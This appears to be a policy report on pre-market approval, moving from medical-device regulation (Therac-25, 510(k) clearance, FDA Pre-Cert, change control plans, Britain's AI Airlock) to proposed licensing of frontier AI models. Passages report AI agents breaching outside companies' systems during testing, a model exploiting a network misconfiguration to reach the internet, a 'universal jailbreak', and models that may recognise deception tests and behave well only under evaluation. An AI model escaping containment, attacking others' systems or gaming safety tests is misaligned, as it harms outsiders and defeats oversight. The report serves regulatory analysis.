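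One person wrote the Therac-25's code over several years, and it evolved from the program for a machine that AECL started developing in 1972, according to *Therac-25 software development and design*. An FDA reviewer complained in a 1986 memo that there seemed to be no proper specification or test plan for the software. AECL had left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis of the machine on the grounds that testing had already reduced them. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, AECL replaced a switch it suspected and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer, although it had not found the cause of the overdose.

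The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986 and rejected several versions of AECL's plan to correct it. In February 1987 AECL told customers it would add a circuit that detects an unsafe pulse of radiation and shuts off the beam. Leveson and Turner point out that the circuit works independently of the software, so it protects patients even from errors that nobody has found.

The Therac-25 accidents helped persuade the FDA to look at how companies write software. In 1991 it told its reviewers what to ask for, including an analysis of software hazards and evidence of testing. From 1997 it required companies to control and document software design. Leveson and Turner note that the Therac-25 was unusual because most computer-related accidents do not involve coding errors.

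The Therac-25 had reached American hospitals without clinical trials. AECL told the FDA that it was equivalent to machines already on the market.

### Clearance by similarity

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Simple devices such as bandages are in class I, and most need no review before sale. The riskiest, such as implanted defibrillators, are in class III and generally need approval based on clinical evidence. Most devices that the FDA reviews are in class II, and their makers seek 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law.

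To get clearance, a company names an earlier device, called a predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent". The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also either have similar technology or be as safe and effective as the predicate without raising different kinds of safety questions. The process costs far less than a drug trial, and the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for more information from the company.

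The weakness is that small differences add up. If device B is like A, C is like B and D is like C, D may not be much like A. In 2005 the FDA cleared a metal hip implant made by DePuy without a clinical trial. Brent Ardaugh and colleagues (2013) traced its predicates back through 95 devices and more than five decades. Some of those devices had gone out of use because they failed too often. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010, after about 93,000 patients had received it. The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that the clearance process was never designed to determine whether a device was safe and effective, and recommended replacing the process.

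An earlier ruling had let patients sue over devices that the FDA had cleared, but in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a class III device blocks most state-law injury suits over its design. The economist Parker Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied types of device that the FDA moved to a less strict class. Companies developed more and better devices of those types, and injuries and deaths did not measurably rise. For some types they fell, which Rogers attributes partly to companies taking more care once patients could sue them. The FDA presumably chose safer types to move, so dropping review for the riskiest devices might turn out differently. Because approval can weaken liability, a legislature that wanted both for software would have to say so in the law.

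### The evidence behind AI devices

By mid-2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. Nearly all went through clearance. Urs Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) found that more than a third of the AI devices they traced had a direct predicate that did not use AI.

Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) looked for published tests on real patient data for 521 AI devices and found none for 43 percent. Only 22 had been through a randomized trial, the usual test for a drug. Some companies may have given the FDA unpublished data, which would help the FDA but not a hospital trying to choose between two products.

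Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, and that about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Devices with no reported clinical testing had more recalls. Sixty is not many, and a recall can mean a small correction rather than an injury, but the early recalls suggest faults that better testing might have caught.

The FDA does not review some health software. A program counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment, and Congress has exempted certain kinds of software, including some tools that let doctors check the reasoning behind a recommendation. A general chatbot can answer the same question as a reviewed device without counting as a device itself, if its maker does not offer it for medical use.

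### Pre-Cert: vetting the developer

Device law assumes that products will change little after review, but software companies may want to release a new version every week. In July 2017 the FDA began the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot to test whether it could vet a company once and then review its products more lightly. Much of what companies submit for each device describes how they work in general, so checking it once could save time for both them and the FDA. A company judged trustworthy could also fix faults faster.

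The participants included Apple, Johnson & Johnson and Roche, according to the Johner Institute's *FDA Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*. There were only nine because a federal paperwork law requires special permission to collect the same information from ten or more. The plan had four parts, which the FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* sets out:

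1. An "excellence appraisal" of the company would examine areas such as product quality and cybersecurity.
2. The FDA would decide whether a particular product needed any review before sale. Some low-risk software from a vetted company might need none.
3. Products that did need review would get a shorter one.
4. The company would monitor how its products performed in use and share the data.

*The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (FDA, 2022) describes two ways the FDA tested the plan. The agency re-examined applications it had already decided to see whether an appraisal could have replaced some of the paperwork. It also took new products from volunteers and compared the normal review with a mock application based on the appraisal. Every real product still went through the normal review.

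Reviewers could use a bare statement that the company had passed its appraisal, or a full report, but short summaries raised more questions than they answered. The FDA also found that measurements of a company's performance over time were more informative than its written procedures. It collected 250 such measures, including complaints, defects and how often a company had to withdraw an update. The finding about written procedures is a reason for caution about the state AI laws that rely mainly on published safety plans.

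The central question was whether a good developer's products need less checking. The FDA concluded that appraising the developer could reduce the need for individual reviews, but could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Those checks were especially valuable for novel and high-risk products. A careful company can still build a program that misreads the scans of a group of patients missing from its training data. The FDA could not yet identify even the low-risk products for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

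The pilot ended in September 2022, largely for legal reasons. The FDA had no power to make companies supply the extra information, and the answers it got were hard to compare. To stay within the law, it could use the new method only for products on the "De Novo" route, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate. Few of the nine companies' products qualified. Each decision on that route also creates rules for every later device of the same kind, including those from companies that nobody had vetted. The FDA said it would need a new law to go further. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022) notes that at least one expert had warned it of this early on. In May 2022, *FDA's software pre-cert program to advance only incrementally* (McCarty, 2022) reported that the year's main device bill would not give the FDA that power.

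The pilot also had flaws that no law would have fixed. The FDA deliberately did not set its appraisal criteria in advance, and it admitted that this made the results too vague to support decisions. Jones (2022) complained in *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that the final report contained no real findings. After five years, the pilot had not established whether highly rated companies' products injure fewer patients. A license for AI companies would depend on a similar link between a good company and a safe product, so its designers would have to choose measures first and then check them against actual harm.

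### Approving changes in advance

In December 2022, three months after the pilot ended, Congress gave the FDA a narrower power. A company can now submit a predetermined change control plan with its first application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make the changes described in it without applying again for each one. Otherwise, it needs new permission for every significant change.

A plan has three parts. The company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks and benefits. For example, the maker of an AI that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it with images from new scanners. The plan could require every new version to find at least 94 percent of the strokes in a set of test scans before the company releases it. The company could not use the plan to start detecting tumors, because that would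 be a new intended use.

Small losses can add up if the plan tests each new version only against the last. Suppose the first version finds 95 percent of strokes, and the plan lets each new version be up to one percentage point worse than the one before. After ten updates the AI might find only 85 percent, though every update followed the plan. A fixed minimum prevents this. Congress dealt with a related problem by requiring competitors that use the device as a predicate to compare their products with the version the FDA reviewed, not with later ones.

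Reusing the same test scans is also risky. If each bad update has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, a company that tries 20 bad updates has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through. Testing on new scans reduces the chance that a company keeps adjusting its AI until it happens to suit one set of scans.

The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the final version widened the scope from machine learning to all AI-enabled device software. The current version dates from August 2025 (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The FDA therefore allows AI in a device to keep changing, but only within limits the agency has already examined. This approach suits planned improvements better than unforeseen changes, which a company can't describe in advance.

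### Britain's learner plates

British law does not yet formally provide for change control plans, though the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates drugs and devices there, supports them. The agency has been testing its approach in a program called AI Airlock. The program worked with seven technologies chosen from 51 applicants between April 2025 and March 2026, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026).

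In February 2026 the program brought together regulators, doctors and companies to discuss which changes should need a new assessment. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records their views, which are not official policy:

| Change to a medical AI | What participants thought |
|---|---|
| More training data from patients like those in earlier tests | Could go ahead under a plan, depending on the testing |
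| Use on children as well as adults | Probably needs a new assessment |
| Use by the public instead of professionals | Widely seen as significant |
| Less human checking of its answers | More likely to be significant, but the line is unclear |
| A change whose effects nobody can monitor | Should not be part of a plan |
| Many small changes over time | Needs watching, but no agreed point at which the product becomes new |

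The last row shows the same problem as the hip implants, but within a single product. Participants wanted guidance on when small updates add up to a new device, but did not settle on a rule.

On September 10, 2026, a commission that the MHRA had set up a year earlier proposed larger changes. New AI models would first get a limited authorization, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the "L-plates" on a British learner driver's car. Hospitals would use the models under close supervision, and the models would have to perform well before getting fuller permission. Monitoring would continue as long as a product was in use, and patients would be able to look up safety problems with particular devices.

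The commission also found that the makers of many AI products put them in the lowest risk class themselves, so regulators know little about these products. Some may need outside review before use, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The commission wants the MHRA to be able to authorize planned changes in advance and to fine companies that break the rules. On October 6 the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, as the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) records, but most still have to be put into practice.

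Learner plates could reduce both of a gatekeeper's errors, because patients would get a promising product sooner and fewer would be exposed to a dangerous one. But hospitals would have to do much of the monitoring. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the charity that did research for the commission, said the real test would be whether the health service had the staff, skills and systems for it. A hospital too busy to check an AI's answers could miss its mistakes and so give it an undeservedly good record.

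Products built on another company's language model are harder to supervise. Participants in the February workshop worried that the model could change without the device maker clearly seeing the change. The maker could insist on a fixed version, but if the supplier later withdrew it, the maker would have to move its patients to a model that no regulator had examined for that use.

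## Approval before release for the most powerful AI models

In the United States, a company that builds a medical device on a general-purpose AI model may need the FDA's permission to sell the device, but no law requires the model's developer to get permission before releasing the model. Several bills in Congress would add such a requirement.

### The idea since 2017

The lawyer Andrew Tutt made an early case for approval before release in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). Tutt doubted that lawsuits and criminal law could cope with complex algorithms, because victims would struggle to trace a harm to its cause. He proposed a federal agency that would set standards for many kinds of algorithm. Only the most dangerous would need the agency's approval, after trials of their safety and effectiveness.

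OpenAI supported licensing in 2023, according to CSIS. In May of that year its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of ability and be able to revoke the licenses. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

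In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, called for an approval system for AI like the FDA's (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). Such a system would put the burden of proof on developers, as drug law puts it on drug companies.

### Break-ins that happened before any release

The debate has shifted more in response to accidents than to arguments. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. None of the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York kept this "kill switch" requirement. Then OpenAI's experimental agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, broke into Hugging Face and other companies. In July 2026, a House bill followed that would let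 the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026).

In September, AI companies disclosed more cases in which agents had breached outside systems during testing, including government websites (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). One internal OpenAI model exploited a mistake in a network's settings to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused some training while it improved its safeguards, according to *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026). In October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about security incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

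These break-ins happened during testing, so requiring approval only before sale would not have prevented them. Unlike an early drug trial, where a dangerous drug injures volunteers, a test of a dangerous AI agent can harm people who have never heard of the test. An approval system for AI therefore needs rules for testing as well as release.

Those rules may be easier to write than a general safety standard. Lorica is cautious about new regulation but thinks security requirements for training make sense. OpenAI has described cutting off live internet access, adding several layers of isolation and using its strongest models to attack those defenses. An inspector could check each measure without deciding whether the model was safe. Researchers still need realistic conditions to test what a model can do in a cyberattack, but Lorica does not think this justifies unrestricted access to other people's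 systems.

### The bills of late 2026

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service). The same week, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Representative Lori Trahan had revised an earlier bill, the FRONTIER Act, in November. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are promoting a stricter bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act.

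For the FRONTIER Act, the table gives the blocking power, threshold and fines in the July version.

| Bill | Who examines models | Who can block them | What triggers coverage | Who answers for harm or violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The new regulator, by withholding approval | Release of an advanced model | No new liability rule reported |
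| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Internal use or release of a frontier model | The developer, for unintended actions its model takes against outsiders |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | The Commerce Secretary, by temporary order | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The developer, through fines |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | A new Department of AI, with full access to laboratories | The department, by refusing a permit | Work on AI that its secretary defines as "advanced" | Companies and individuals, with prison terms of up to 20 years |

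The MONITOR Act is the closest to drug law, because a developer would have to wait for approval. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let a developer go ahead unless an official blocked it. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the process. The largest developers would hire a licensed organization to assess their safety measures continuously. If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a full written one. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

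This is more like an order to stop work on a dangerous building site than like drug approval. It burdens careful developers less, but it works only if someone notices the danger in time. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026), the November revision added the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI trains a more powerful successor by itself, and made the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. The July version would have barred states from adding their own rules on the same subjects.

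The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with what happens inside companies. Its evaluators would test models before developers used them internally, which might have caught some of the agents that broke out in 2026. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require human oversight of their development. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models hack other companies. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three Commerce Department bills but criticize its timing, because emergency powers would start almost at once but most of the other measures would wait 18 months.

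The draft's liability rule could help outsiders whose systems an AI agent damages, since they would otherwise usually have to prove negligence. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, would give a developer's other duties consequences.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing companies instead. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States, according to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). This would include firms that only write simple applications, which could do far less damage than a frontier model.

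None of this is close to becoming law. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree, and President Trump could still veto the result. Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of the three Commerce Department bills.

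### What the White House already does

The Trump administration has come close to running an approval system without a law. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its most capable model, Mythos, too dangerous for general release and gave it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. CSIS reports that the model could find thousands of flaws in major operating systems by itself. Anthropic widened access in July after the federal government approved it, according to Gadinis (2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*).

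OpenAI held back a model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress reports that the company had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 but began with a limited preview for partners whose names it had shared with the government. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. CAISI also has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. On June 12 the government used its export powers to block people who were not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

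Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize this practice. That would be an improvement for developers as well as the public. Companies volunteer their models under a June order that disclaims any approval requirement, so they have no legal standard to meet and no deadline for an answer. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the White House may wait anyway, but another could refuse, and the government would have to find some other power to stop it.

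The administration has since added more voluntary measures. On September 29 the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on model safety with Trump. In October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February 2027. Hashim and colleagues reported on December 4 that the task force had also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. That gives developers only a few weeks to choose auditors and agree on what they should check.

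### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act is binding but does not require approval before release. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, are presumed to pose this risk. Their developers must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models as posing a systemic risk, and that its rules cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights as well as catastrophes.

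Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or remove it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As with meat plants, the company does its own checks first, and officials can intervene if they find those checks inadequate.

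Withdrawal could work quickly against a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can cut off European users. It is less suited to the accidents of 2026. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so people could dispute whether the Act covers a break-in by an unreleased agent.

### What a model would have to prove

Approval can protect the public only if regulators can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. This is part of the fifth premise, that the conditions behind successful oversight elsewhere exist for software or can be created. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined whether a system like drug approval would suit frontier models. Approval regulation, as they define it, combines minimum experiments with a government license that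 depends at least partly on the results, and both parts are difficult for AI.

Regulators can judge a cancer drug by whether patients who take it live longer than patients who don't. A general-purpose model has many uses, so there is no single result to measure. It is also unclear what counts as the product. The same model may answer questions in one company's app and operate a computer in another's, with different tools and safeguards, so a regulator could approve the model and still miss the danger in a particular use. Carpenter and Ezell add that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some harms, that harm can spread beyond the user, and that several companies may share the work of building and deploying a system.

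The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to set a standard. A developer meets its benchmark by reducing the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model will bring $50 billion of benefits but might cause a $1 trillion disaster, it should pass only if the chance of disaster is below 5 percent. But no existing test can reliably tell a 1 percent chance from a 10 percent chance of something that has never happened, so assessors have no reliable way to apply the benchmark.

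Narrower questions can have a measurable answer. In a 2024 trial, OpenAI asked 100 people, half biologists with doctorates and half students, to work out the steps for creating a biological threat. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts with GPT-4 and 0.25 points higher for students with it, but neither difference was statistically significant. The trial measured written answers rather than the ability to make a weapon, but it had a control group and a defined outcome, as a drug trial does. A regulator could require a much larger trial of this kind and set a limit on how much help a model may give.

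Tests for deception are harder to trust, because a model may recognize them. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 60 percent of the dangerous ones but also fails 10 percent of the safe ones. A regulator using it would block six dangerous models and nine safe ones, and fewer than 5 percent of the 85 approved models would be dangerous. The test would be worthwhile if the average harm from a dangerous model were more than one and a half times the benefit lost by blocking a safe one. But if dangerous models learned to behave well during the test, so that it caught only 10 percent of them, approval would give the public no information about a model's safety, because one in ten approved models would be dangerous, the same share as before testing.

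Carpenter and Ezell expect that better evaluations and experience with other forms of AI regulation could overcome some of the problems with approval. A first approval law could therefore cover the few dangers that researchers can already measure, such as help with biological weapons or the ability to break out of a test environment, and lawmakers could add others as the tests improved. The approval would need to state what it covered, or the public might take it as an assurance about deception too.

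### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Regulators can also fail because the company knows more than they do. Boeing's 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the plane's nose down without any command from the pilots. During development, Boeing raised the most that MCAS could move the horizontal tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but important FAA officials did not know about the change. The FAA, which had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, approved the plane in 2017. Faulty sensor readings then set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

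The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. An AI regulator would start out knowing less about what it was approving than the FAA did. The FAA had decades of experience with aircraft, and MCAS was an ordinary program that engineers could read, whereas even an AI model's developers cannot fully explain its behavior.

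Congress responded to the crashes by strengthening the approval process. A 2020 law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can act without the pilots' commands, and gives the agency more control over the company employees who check designs on its behalf. The plane returned to service in the United States after 20 months, with software that compares readings from two sensors. An AI law could similarly require developers to report any late change that gives a model more power to act by itself, and to repeat the relevant tests.

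Governments are sometimes at least as well informed as AI companies. Gadinis mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and found a "universal jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards that works for many kinds of request. Officials also know more than AI companies about some dangers, such as the design of nuclear weapons, because much of that knowledge is secret. In Shavell's theory, regulation has the advantage over liability when the regulator knows more about the risk than the company does.

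A regulator's knowledge also depends on having enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an approval requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with new models. Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand the models. But the institute counts only about five frontier laboratories and suggests that, with so few, the government could test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could.

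Suppose each of the five laboratories releases four models a year, and each review takes eight evaluators six weeks. The reviews would take 960 person-weeks a year, or about 20 full-time staff. If the law also required a review before internal use, and each laboratory began using a new version every week, the agency would need about 260 staff. Reviewing models before internal use protects better against runaway agents, so the agency would need quick automated tests for routine versions and a rule for deciding which versions have changed enough to need a full review.

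### Models that anyone can download

An American regulator cannot forbid a laboratory in another country from training a model, but it can bar companies from selling that model to Americans, as the EU does in its own market. A sales ban works poorly if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can then download and run a copy, and no authority can recall them all.

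Open weights are an argument for requiring domestic developers to get approval before release. A regulator can have a model switched off if it proves dangerous while running on its developer's computers, but nobody can recall weights once they are published. Lawmakers could reasonably require stronger evidence of safety before weights are released. They would have to weigh this against the value of open models to researchers and small companies, which could no longer freely use models that were refused approval.

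Requiring approval can keep a powerful capability from attackers only until foreign laboratories publish an equivalent model. If those laboratories are six months behind and publish whatever they build, attackers will have an equally capable model in about six months, however strict the American regulator is. That delay can still be valuable. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos gave defenders about three months to find and repair flaws before wider access. A review that lasted years would give no further protection against attackers, though it would still prevent accidents with the American model itself.

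Governments also try to control the chips that developers need for training, but the United States has applied this control unevenly. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, according to licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November. None had shipped as of May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping its H200 chips to China. Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Requiring approval before release in the United States will protect Americans less if the government lets the same capability develop abroad without safety conditions.

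The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a related objection in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). As training gets cheaper, more people can build a model of a given ability, so a regulator has to watch more of them. A 100-day training run of 10²⁶ operations needs around 29,000 chips, if each does 400 trillion useful operations a second. Few organizations have that many. But if better methods halve the computation needed for the same ability each year, then after four years a developer could train such a model in the same time with about 1,800 chips. That training run would also fall below both the FRONTIER Act's threshold and the EU's.

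A fixed threshold would therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act lets the regulator raise its threshold but not lower it. This helps small developers as computing gets cheaper, but it does not help the public as small models get stronger. Under the Ban Superintelligence Act, by contrast, Wilkins reports that the secretary would have total authority to define "advanced" AI and could adjust the definition as the technology changed. The EU's approach falls between the two, combining a numerical threshold that developers can check in advance with a power to designate particular models below it.

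### Who can afford to comply

Approval can also protect the companies that already have it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies, which would be dangerous because many products would then depend on the same few models and share their flaws. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Neel Guha and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere also warn that licensing could reduce competition, and argue that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing can each fail to address the harm that prompted them.

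A fixed cost is harder on a small company. If approval costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, but 40 percent for one that earns $50 million. A new company might also run out of money while waiting for a decision.

The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by adding duties as companies grow. In the July version, every developer above the computing threshold would have to publish a report on each new model, disclose critical incidents and obey emergency orders. Written safety frameworks and annual audits would apply only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Continuous outside assessment would begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The largest companies would therefore pay for most of the oversight, but a small company's model could be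 just as dangerous. An approval law could avoid this weakness by having the government pay to test small developers' models.

Established AI developers may do more harm by weakening the rules than by demanding strict ones to exclude rivals. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage, but only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Legislators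 need the developers' technical knowledge to write these rules, so they also need advisers who understand the models and do not work for the companies.

### A standards board instead of an agency

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, objects to an AI agency because it would answer to the president. Since the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president has controlled every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. The president could fire the head of an AI regulator for blocking a favored company's model, or for refusing to block a critic's. The MONITOR, SAFE and FRONTIER bills all put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss.

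The hearing, expiry dates and judicial review in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would help a company that the government had blocked without good reason, but they would do little if the government ignored a real danger. States could fill part of that gap, since the three bills would let them have stricter laws. In November, a report commissioned by California's governor recommended that the state be able to issue emergency shutdown orders and limit recursive self-improvement.

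Gadinis would instead have an independent board write safety standards and a body of auditors check that each laboratory follows them. The proposal follows the example of accounting, where professional bodies set up a committee in London in 1973 to write international standards. American securities regulators refused to recognize the committee's rules until it changed, so a new board replaced it in 2001. The board's members worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public authorities has been able to veto appointments to the foundation, which oversees the board, but it cannot veto the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

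Such a board could work with the safety frameworks that AI companies already publish and the elaborate internal reviews that some of them have. Gadinis reports that Microsoft's review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once led the company to refuse to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But outsiders lack an independent check that a company followed its own process, and a common standard to check it against.

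Accounting is a less reassuring example when it comes to auditors, because companies choose and pay their own. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001, and Congress then created a public body to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Lorica makes a similar point about credit rating agencies, which were paid before the 2008 financial crisis by the banks selling the securities they rated. Lorica would prefer something closer to the product tester UL. An AI standards board could assign auditors to companies and pay them from a common fund, so that a laboratory could not choose a lenient one.

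Independent boards can also be slow. The International Accounting Standards Board published its standard for insurance contracts in 2017, about 20 years after work on it began. An AI board would have to issue temporary standards within months, even where experts disagreed. It would also face the same shortage of reliable tests as a government agency, because a private body has no better way to find out whether a model is deceiving it.

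A bad audit also needs to have consequences. Accounting standards have force because governments make listed companies follow them and investors avoid companies that don't. If AI developers could ignore a bad audit, the board would depend on publicity and large customers to put pressure on them. Congress could instead forbid the release of a frontier model without a clean audit. That would again be approval before release, but a private auditor would make the decision, and the courts would enforce it rather than the president's appointees.
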